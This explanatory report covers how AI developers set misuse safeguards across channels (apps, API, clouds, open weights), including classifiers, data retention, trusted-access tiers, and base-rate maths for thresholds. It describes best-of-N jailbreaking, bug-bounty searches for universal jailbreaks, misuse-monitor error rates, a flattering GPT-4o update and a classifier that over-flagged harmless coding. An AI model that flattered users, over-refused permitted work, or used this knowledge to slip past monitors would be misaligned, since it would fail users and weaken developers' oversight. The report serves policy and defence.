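# Setting AI misuse safeguards for different deployment channels and their users

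## Deployment channels, safeguards and base rates

Companies that develop large AI models usually offer the same model through several deployment channels. A person may use it through a consumer app, an employer's subscription, or another firm's product built on the model. Some developers open another channel by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Developers add safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to decline some requests, scanning for dangerous requests with software, and checking who the customer is. Whether these safeguards should be equally strict in every channel is unsettled, because the channels may have different shares of users who mean harm, and they differ in how much the developer can see and control.

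Should an AI model give the same answer to everyone who makes the same request? Suppose three people ask, in identical words, for a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a known software flaw. One uses a free chat app account identified only by an email address. Another is a security engineer using a bank's business account, who wants to confirm that last week's patch fixed the flaw. The third runs a downloaded model on their own computer, where no company sees the request.

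The same request can come from different users and through different channels, so its wording alone can't determine which safeguards should apply. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows two replies to a request for an exploit of a flaw in the web-programming tool React that became public in December 2025. With default settings, GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead, or the chat stopped with a warning. For a user in a trusted access programme, which loosens some safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it against. OpenAI chose to vary the safeguards by user. It could have varied them by channel or applied the same ones to everyone, but it couldn't have made such distinctions for a downloaded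 model.

### The six channels

One model can be available through most of these channels at once. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is available in the company's apps, on its developer platform, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of its most capable models.

In a **consumer app**, the developer runs the whole service, holds the account and can store the conversation, and the account holder is normally the person typing. In a **business plan**, the developer has a contract with an organisation, such as a bank, whose administrator decides which employees get access. The contract determines how much past activity the developer can review. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards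 with our customers* describes an intermediate arrangement. The logs sit in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems analyse them, and any flags go to the customer's staff.

An **API** (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. The customer may be one programmer or a company with a million users. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. These logs can include prompts and answers, but customers can apply to have that content left out.

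On a **cloud platform**, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft sells access to models that other companies developed. The developer may be unable to see the logs even when they exist. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, by default AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review what a classifier flags, but none of the stored text goes to Anthropic. Amazon's cloud also hosts a separate version of Anthropic's platform where Anthropic does handle the stored data, so a developer's access can differ even within one cloud. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI gave its reduced view of the user, the environment and the purpose as a reason for limiting its most permissive models on third-party platforms.

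A **third-party product** is an app that another company builds on the model, such as a tutoring service or a coding tool. The model's developer knows the company and sees what the product sends, but can't tell which person is using it unless the company passes along an identifier. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that its customers attach a stable code to each end user, scrambled so that it reveals no personal information. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that supplies no codes can temporarily lose access for its entire organisation after suspicious activity, while one that supplies them may lose access only for the one user involved.

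**Downloadable weights** are unlike other deployment channels. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off external filters and can weaken the model's trained refusals by training it further. No one can monitor use centrally or recall the model. They give the example of OpenAI, which reversed an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering but has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Developers can instead limit access to the weights, for example to approved researchers. Once the weights are public, identity checks and monitoring fall to the sites that distribute the model and the firms that host it, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the main remaining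 levers.

| Channel | Identity the developer sees | Conversation | End user | What the developer can still change after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Account, plus payment details on paid plans | Yes, usually stored | Usually the account holder | Model, filters, limits, access |
| Business plan | The organisation | Yes; storage depends on the contract | Staff accounts that the customer manages | The same, within the contract |
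| API | The paying customer | Yes; stored unless the customer has an exemption | Only if the customer supplies a code | Model, filters, limits, access |
| Cloud platform | Often only what the cloud company passes on | Logs often stay with the cloud company | Rarely | Model and filters; the cloud company can also suspend accounts |
| Third-party product | The company behind the product | What the product sends | A code at most | The same as for the API, for the whole product or one coded user |
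| Downloadable weights | None | None | None | Nothing in copies already downloaded |

A company can use software to check a request as it passes through, and can also keep the request to review later. Zero data retention prevents the later review. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems, for instance, still apply to traffic from customers whose data it does not keep.

### The safeguards

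**Trained refusals** come first because the developer builds them into the model itself. They apply in every channel, including downloaded models, until someone trains them out. A developer that wants different refusals for different customers can train a second version, as OpenAI did with a variant of GPT-5.4 for security work.

**Classifiers** are separate automated systems that score requests or answers for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several at once, each looking for a particular kind of harm. When one flags possible misuse, the system can give the model extra instructions that steer its reply instead of blocking it. Most classifiers read text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one that reads the model's internal activity at every token (a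 word or piece of a word), so it can flag misuse partway through an answer.

With **fallback**, a less capable model answers a flagged request instead of the request being refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to attempts to copy the model's abilities, and it notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company said it had tuned the system in a way that would also catch some harmless requests, and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model.

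**Rate limits** cap how much one account can ask in a given period. They help against attacks that depend on volume, such as "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. OpenAI may also delay an answer to a suspect user while it runs further checks.

**Identity checks** tie an account to a person or a firm. In its *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a business registration number.

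**Stored logs and human review** catch misuse that is not visible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of espionage and extortion campaigns, which a system can detect only by analyzing many requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for customers without stored data had this gap because they assessed each interaction separately. Even where logs exist, people rarely read them. At Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can open a stored conversation, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

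The last safeguard is the **account ban**, which normally follows milder penalties. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes from warnings through throttling and suspension to termination. OpenAI responded to high-risk GPT-5 requests with an error message and a warning email, then removed access if the requests continued, usually after seven days. A ban works only if the person can't return under a new name, so OpenAI tells the companies that build on its models to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

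A developer deciding how to treat a channel can adjust roughly three things. The first is the *refusal threshold*, the strength of evidence of misuse at which the system blocks, refuses or reroutes a request. This threshold is implicit in trained refusals and an explicit number in a classifier. A lower threshold is stricter. Anthropic says it blocks some requests that are probably fine as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The second is *monitoring*, which covers what the developer keeps, for how long, and who may look at it. Most bans result from monitoring. The third is *friction*, any step that makes use slower, more difficult or more expensive, including rate limits, delays, identity checks and payment requirements.

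Blocking thresholds, monitoring and friction before access can partly substitute for one another. For API customers with zero data retention, OpenAI adds blocks on individual cybersecurity requests to the account-level measures it applies to everyone, in effect using a stricter threshold to compensate for less monitoring. Trusted access allows a looser threshold but adds friction before users get access.

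### Base rates and what a flag is worth

How strict a threshold should be depends partly on how common malicious requests are. The *base rate* is the share of users, or of requests of a given kind, that are malicious, regardless of evidence about any individual case. The base rate for users can differ considerably from the rate for requests, since one attacker may send hundreds of prompts and most of a criminal's prompts may be innocent. The base rate is presumably far higher among requests for exploits than among requests for recipes.

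A safeguard produces a *false positive* when it blocks or flags an honest request or user, and a *false negative* when it lets a malicious one through. If a classifier blocks the bank engineer's exploit request, that is a false positive even if the classifier worked exactly as its designers intended. Anthropic concedes this about exploit work, where only context (who is doing it, and with whose permission) separates legitimate cases from harmful ones.

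In this invented example, a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It runs unchanged in two channels that each receive ten million requests. In the first channel 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and in the second 1 in 100,000. The results are as follows.

| | 1 in 1,000 malicious | 1 in 100,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 10,000 | 100 |
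| Caught | 9,500 | 95 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 500 | 5 |
| Honest requests flagged (false positives) | 99,900 | 99,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 8.7% | about 0.095% |

If *b* is the base rate of malicious requests, *d* the share of malicious requests caught and *f* the share of honest requests flagged, the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Equivalently, a flag multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by *d*/*f*, here 95. Although that is strong evidence, it raises odds of 1 to 99,999 to only about 1 to 1,053.

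The safeguards produce about 100,000 false positives among honest users' requests in each channel, but they provide only a hundredth as much protection in the second. Most proposals to treat channels differently are based on this comparison.

Real detectors can do worse than the invented one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for a different problem, AI agents that an outsider has taken over, but the same arithmetic applies. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, one detector had 7.6% of its flags correct when attacks made up 2% of cases, and 0.4% when they made up 0.1%. A simple detector based on word counts did better, with more than half of its flags correct at the 2% rate. In the cyber-misuse study, Alfano and colleagues' classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult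 set of harmless sessions. At the same setting, a second language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

The detector that was right in 7.6% of its flags raised an alarm on 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and on 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases chosen to be difficult. So *f* may also differ between channels. A security firm's account may have almost no criminal users and still set off many alarms, because its legitimate work looks like crime.

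A flag can still be useful at a low base rate, but the base rate limits what a developer can reasonably do with it. In the second channel, banning an account on a single flag would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. A few seconds' delay, or an answer from a weaker model, harms an honest user much less than a ban. Developers can also send flagged requests to a second, more expensive check. If that check were as good as the first and made its errors independently, a request that both flagged would be malicious about 90% of the time in the first channel and about 8% in the second. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since two classifiers will often flag the same harmless requests.

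There are three competing views on how a developer should respond. Some people would set safeguards by channel, with stricter thresholds, closer monitoring or more friction where malicious users are more common or the developer can see less of what users do. Others would keep one standard everywhere, because they think an exploit does the same damage whichever channel it comes from and attackers will look for the channel with the weakest safeguards. A third group would judge the individual user, because they consider the channel a poor substitute for evidence about who the user is, what they have done before and what they are authorised to do.

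## How AI companies vary safeguards between channels today

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine the three approaches. Each sets one set of default safeguards for a model, loosens some of them for customers it has checked, and then restricts the channels through which those customers can use the looser version. Both companies rewrote their rules several times during 2026, and some of the arrangements in force in early December are explicitly temporary.

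### One model under two names

Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has some of the safeguards removed and is available only to approved customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing. It then released both models as version 5 on June 9, version 5.1 at the end of August, and version 5.2 on November 9.

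At the June launch, Fable fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 for risky requests, while Mythos answered them itself in the areas where Anthropic had lifted the safeguards. Anthropic designed the cybersecurity classifier to catch exploits as well as other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving from one compromised computer to the next.

In Anthropic's tests, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks while the classifiers were running. For those tests, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, and nobody tried to get around the classifiers. In a separate bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, participants tried for more than 1,000 hours and found no "universal jailbreak", meaning a method that unlocks almost any forbidden request. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

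Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June it was no longer certain that this was enough. Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and it did so better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The viruses in the test are used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The fallback therefore covered most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic also planned a separate programme to give a small number of life-science researchers access to the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. By September, vetted partners in both fields had access to Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

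Anthropic's launch announcement describes one set of classifiers for Fable, with no separate settings for the apps, the API or the cloud platforms. The company has since changed that set for everyone at once. It temporarily suspended both models after launch, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

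Anthropic makes one distinction based on the channel itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it, and that the risk is much lower when the user can only receive a particular kind of output, such as a patch or a security alert.

Claude Security, a tool for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, lets users scan code with Mythos but not send it prompts. A user picks a body of code, Mythos scans it, and the tool returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. To write the patch, the user switches to whichever models their organisation already has, and a person must approve the result. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

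Restricting the output leaves some risk, because an accurate description of an unpatched flaw also helps attackers. Anthropic responds that the scans are for code the customer owns. Turning a list of findings into an attack is still much harder than asking the model to write the attack.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Security professionals who want to prompt the model directly must apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026 it had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet, which are Anthropic's less capable models. It now has three tiers, and all of them include Mythos. Anthropic sets these conditions:

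| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
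| Plans | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API |
| Approved users | No default limit; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | No set target |

Anthropic excludes only the Free plan altogether from reduced cybersecurity safeguards. A bug bounty hunter on Pro, a consumer plan, can prove their identity and then use Mythos with reduced safeguards, but can't get the two higher tiers.

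Anthropic asks for much more evidence at higher tiers. A Defense applicant verifies their identity and describes their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house testers need proof of an established security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They also name the team's lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's skill through certifications, published work or a redacted report. A specialist testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. Smaller firms without such a credential can combine weaker proofs, including a client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic reviews each Specialized application with the US government.

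Applicants must also protect their access once approved, since a stolen account would carry the same permissions. Defense customers currently need multi-factor authentication and must replace their API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days. From December 15 they will need phishing-resistant login, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team customers also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, but Anthropic wants sources it can check independently for applicants' credentials and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

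An organisation's plan determines how precisely it can assign its access. On Enterprise plans, an administrator assigns access by role. API customers assign it to a workspace, a separate area for a project or team. On Team plans, access always applies to every user. API customers who exceed the Red Team or Specialized user limit lose the programme's access in every workspace until they are back under the limit.

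Some organisations can't join through any channel. An earlier October version of Anthropic's rules listed reasons including having a main business outside defensive security and being in a legal environment where they could be compelled to hand over their access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those firms are more likely to pass the capabilities on.

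Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a second approval for each service or product. Here Anthropic returns to the question of who can steer the model:

- In a *managed service*, the firm's staff use Claude and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- In a *constrained product*, clients use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic wasn't reviewing applications for these in early October. It has since started to, but only for Defense Access and only if data retention is on.
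- An *unconstrained product* is anything else that faces customers, such as a tool that lets them write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications.

A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme. Even approved users may not use Claude for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data, and approval does not change the biology safeguards.

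### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its equivalent earlier. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI called its most capable model for cybersecurity so far. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it planned to move from checking whole accounts to checking individual requests in most cases, and that it aimed for very few users to need the programme.

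By April, OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse security work less often. In May, OpenAI launched a broader programme called Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On August 10, it divided Daybreak access into two tiers, Blue and Red.

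Descriptions of Blue differ. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that it included GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cybersecurity guardrails. OpenAI's own announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, instead described safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". Some refusals do remain, even for Red customers. Which models refuse less now depends on both the tier and the model, as OpenAI sets out:

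| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
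| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic lets the same kind of person use its newest model, Mythos 5.2, but only for the defensive work in the lowest tier. OpenAI mainly limits which model a lightly checked user can get, while Anthropic mainly limits what they can do with it.

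Reduced refusals are off by default, even after approval. OpenAI first approves the organisation, and an administrator then enables Daybreak for particular people or API projects. The user must also turn it on for the request, with a switch in the Codex coding app or a setting in the API call. An approved organisation's ordinary traffic therefore stays under the standard safeguards, which reduces what an intruder or a careless employee would get automatically.

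OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. The company also considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor is a judgement about benefit, and would favour a firm that protects many others over an equally honest one that protects only itself.

Approved organisations may not pass Daybreak on to their customers or build it into products that outsiders use. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. Axios reported in August that companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could put the models into their security products and services.

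OpenAI also offers Daybreak through at least one outside cloud, although it warned in April that permissive models might be limited there. For Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, OpenAI lists one model per tier: a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red.

### What the companies store and who can read it

Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about whether a business customer can use the strongest models without letting the provider keep its data.

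Since June 9, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for Mythos-class models on its own services and on other companies' clouds. This changed little in most channels, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, and Claude chat for Enterprise customers already had standard retention. Organisations with zero data retention did have to change, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. API customers can turn retention on for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, while organisations on Microsoft's platform need a separate subscription.

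Anthropic expected its data-retention rule to be unpopular. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI instead previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on August 19, arguing in part that retention requirements conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its scheme for customer-held logs. The timing suggests commercial pressure, though Anthropic had also worked on the design with more than 100 customers. Many of them must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own cleared staff to review any flags.

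Enterprise Frontier Safeguards changes only how data is stored and reviewed, not the model's behaviour or its rate limits. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn, and it was still not generally available when the company last updated the Cyber Verification Program's rules. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Some products built on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, including in response to misuse.

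OpenAI's system also looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. When the automated review finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the problem but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation, for example to appeal a penalty.

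By late 2026, OpenAI had several arrangements for API customers, with different amounts of visibility:

| Arrangement | Content kept | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: standard for Mythos-class models | All, for 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers, usually after a flag |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A rolling window, which can sit in the customer's cloud | The customer's staff |
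| OpenAI: default for the API | Prompts and answers may be in logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | In encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | What classifiers flag as a possible violation | OpenAI |

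OpenAI can impose either of the last two on a customer that normally has zero retention by making particular models ineligible for zero retention. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer with a privacy contract can therefore still come under closer review if OpenAI suspects a problem.

The companies differ in who acts on a flag. OpenAI uses the limited signal to decide whether to enforce its rules. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic leaves the response to the customer's staff, although its real-time classifiers keep running. This arrangement suits a bank dealing with a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would do little to stop a customer that is itself the attacker, so it matters more which customers Anthropic makes eligible.

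None of these privacy options is available to ordinary consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that zero retention had never applied to OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that it can review them manually, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

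### The special case of Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic's verification programme normally requires data retention, so that people can review suspicious activity by users with looser safeguards. Anthropic says Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. AWS staff can review flagged traffic, so Anthropic presumably means review by its own staff.

For now, Bedrock customers can join the programme and get reduced safeguards only if they have an exemption from data retention, not if AWS stores their data. Anthropic has already agreed to do without stored data for exempt customers, so the lack of human review on Bedrock doesn't break any condition. Customers who take up Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will be able to apply once it is ready, because their own staff will review the flags.

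Other clouds don't have this problem. On Google's Agent Platform, an approved customer turns on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. All three tiers are also available on Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data. A company could therefore be ineligible through one Amazon service but eligible through another.

### Which differences follow risk

The same customer can face different access rules on different channels. Suppose a bank's in-house testers qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. They can use it through Anthropic's API or Claude Platform on AWS, but on Bedrock they also need an exemption from data retention, and with only a Team plan they couldn't have it at all. Because the testers and their purpose are the same in each case, these differences can't reflect how trustworthy the bank is.

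The Bedrock rule comes from a technical limit that affects monitoring, and Anthropic expects to remove it. The Team restriction probably has a similar origin, since an administrator who can't give access to only some users would have to give an exploit-writing model to the whole staff. In a smaller example, OpenAI always applies standard safeguards to GPT-6.1 Terra when requests come through Chat Completions, an older way of sending requests to its API. Nothing suggests that people who use the older method are more dangerous.

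Two organisations using the same API can send identical requests for an exploit and get different answers because one has shown who it is and what it is authorised to test. This difference does follow risk, as far as credentials and background checks can measure it. OpenAI's rule that its newest general models need Red approval also seems to follow risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when misused, even if the share of malicious users stays the same.

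Companies mostly grant exemptions from data retention for privacy and contractual reasons. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for organisations whose legal or privacy obligations make it difficult for a provider to hold their data. These organisations may well have few malicious users, but a hospital qualifies because of its duties to patients, and an equally honest individual on a consumer plan has no such option. The exemption also leaves Anthropic with less information to check whether its assumption about these customers is right.

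Rules for products that serve outside customers are the clearest example of safeguards that vary by channel because of risk. Anthropic allows more when a firm's clients receive finished work than when they can write prompts, and OpenAI doesn't let firms use Daybreak for customer-facing traffic unless they join a separate programme. In both cases, the AI company has checked the firm but not its customers. The two companies' programme rules include no rate of malicious use for any plan or platform, so these limits are based on what an unknown user could do with the model, not on how often such users have tried to misuse it.

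## The case for setting safeguards by channel

A developer that knew how often people misuse each channel could set that channel's safeguards to match. The argument for this starts from the claim that the same model carries different risks depending on who uses it. When OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme in April 2026, it wrote that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the signs that they are trustworthy, and their level of access.

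*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an OpenAI action plan from the same month, said that vetting, monitoring and security requirements should increase as a model becomes more powerful or refuses less. OpenAI rejected unrestricted release, but it also rejected limiting the models to a small group of approved partners, because criminals can already do real damage with mid-range models and will adopt whatever comes next. OpenAI also wants to be able to change its safeguards after launch. If the risk rises, it can block more requests, cut quotas, make users log in again or move them to a lower tier.

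The case for setting safeguards by channel rests mainly on differences between users. A bank with a contract, for example, has more to lose from misuse than someone with a new free account. Developers often know little about the person behind a request, but they usually know which channel it came through, so they can set safeguards by channel instead.

### Differential access

The most detailed version of this view is differential access, a strategy proposed in 2025 for AI with cybersecurity abilities. It aims to distribute those abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Its proponents think developers too often look only at how criminals could misuse a capability, without checking whether important defenders could use it safely. Attackers may get similar abilities anyway, by using open models slightly behind the frontier or stealing a better model. Defenders who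 had no access in the meantime would then be less prepared, which the proponents call an "offensive overhang".

They describe three options, which a developer can combine:

| Option | When it fits | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Opens access widely, sometimes by publishing weights, and encourages defenders to adopt the model |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Sets tiers, checks identities and controls which abilities each tier gets |
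| Deny by Default | The highest risks, such as giving a small criminal group the hacking skill of a state | Admits a few vetted defenders and monitors them continuously |

The choice depends on how capable the model is, which organisations want access, and what the developer hopes to achieve by granting it. The proponents recommend a capability scale based on the UK AI Security Institute's, running from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's highest score in any area sets its level, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. A developer can lower the effective level by adding safeguards.

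They judge organisations by *maturity* and *criticality*. A mature organisation has good security and the staff to adopt new tools. A critical one provides something many others depend on, such as an operating system or a power grid. Every organisation with advanced access should also meet minimum conditions, including no history of malicious behaviour and a way to oversee its own use of the model.

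In one illustration, the makers of major operating systems get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards. A water company is a harder case because an attack on it could be disastrous and it may have nobody who can run such a model safely. The proponents would give such organisations extra support, or reach them through the firms that already supply their security.

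In another of their schemes, a government or another operator uses a very capable system to run test attacks on organisations' networks. As with Claude Security, the customer gets only the results and has no access to the model, so this is close to a rule based purely on the channel.

The proponents concede that tiers are slow and complicated to run and may widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Schools and water utilities are attractive targets but would struggle to pass the checks that a large technology company passes easily.

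A newer proposal gives good users less influence over the outcome. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. They place each system in the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, autonomy, field or intended use. A frontier model offered for teaching would stay in the frontier tier, because its stated purpose can't lower the tier set by its capability. They would also have independent evaluation bodies define the tiers, while the differential access proposal leaves the choice to developers.

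### The threshold rule

Neither proposal specifies how much evidence of misuse should lead to a refusal. Cost-sensitive classification, the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with errors that are not equally harmful, provides a way to set that threshold.

Suppose a developer can either answer a request or refuse it. Let *p* be the base rate of malicious requests of this kind in the channel (*b* in the earlier formula). Let *L* be the expected harm of helping a malicious user, and *B* the loss from refusing an honest one. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cause no loss and that a refusal prevents the harm completely.

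After looking at the request, the developer thinks it is malicious with probability *q*. Answering then costs *qL* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *q*)*B*. Refusing is better when *qL* is larger than (1 − *q*)*B*, which is the same as

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The remaining step is to get from the evidence to *q*. Let *R* be the number of times as likely the evidence is to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of malice after seeing the evidence are *R* times the odds before:

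*q* / (1 − *q*) = *R* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Combining the two, the developer should refuse when

*R* > (*B*/*L*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The required probability of malice, *B*/(*B* + *L*), doesn't depend on *p*. If *B* and *L* are the same in two channels, the developer should refuse at the same probability of malice in both. Only the evidence needed to reach that probability differs between them. Supporters of channel-specific thresholds can therefore answer the objection that they hold some customers to a different standard. A free user and a bank employee face the same standard, but the free user's request needs less evidence to meet it because it starts with a higher probability of malice.

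If *B* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, helping one attacker is as bad as refusing a thousand honest people, and the developer should refuse when the chance of malice is above 1 in 1,001. In a channel where 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, an average request is almost at that threshold, so the cut-off for *R* is about 1. In a channel where 1 in 100,000 is malicious, the cut-off is about 100.

In the earlier example, a classifier caught 95% of malicious requests and flagged 1% of honest ones, so a flag has an *R* of 95. That is far above the cut-off in the first channel and just below it in the second. With ten million requests, blocking every flagged request in the first channel reduces the total loss from 10 million to about 600,000. In the second channel, it raises the loss slightly, from 100,000 to about 105,000, because the 95 attacks it stops would have done less harm than blocking 99,999 honest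 requests does.

The absence of a flag is also evidence. An unflagged request is about 20 times as likely to come from an honest user as from a malicious one, so its *R* is about 0.05. The next table applies the rule to flagged and unflagged requests at four levels of harm, with *B* still 1.

| *L* | Cut-off at 1 in 1,000 | Cut-off at 1 in 100,000 | Flagged requests | Unflagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
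| 1 | About 1,000 | About 100,000 | Answer in both channels | Answer in both |
| 1,000 | About 1 | About 100 | Refuse only in the first | Answer in both |
| 1,000,000 | About 0.001 | About 0.1 | Refuse in both | Refuse only in the first |
| 100,000,000 | About 0.00001 | About 0.001 | Refuse in both | Refuse in both |

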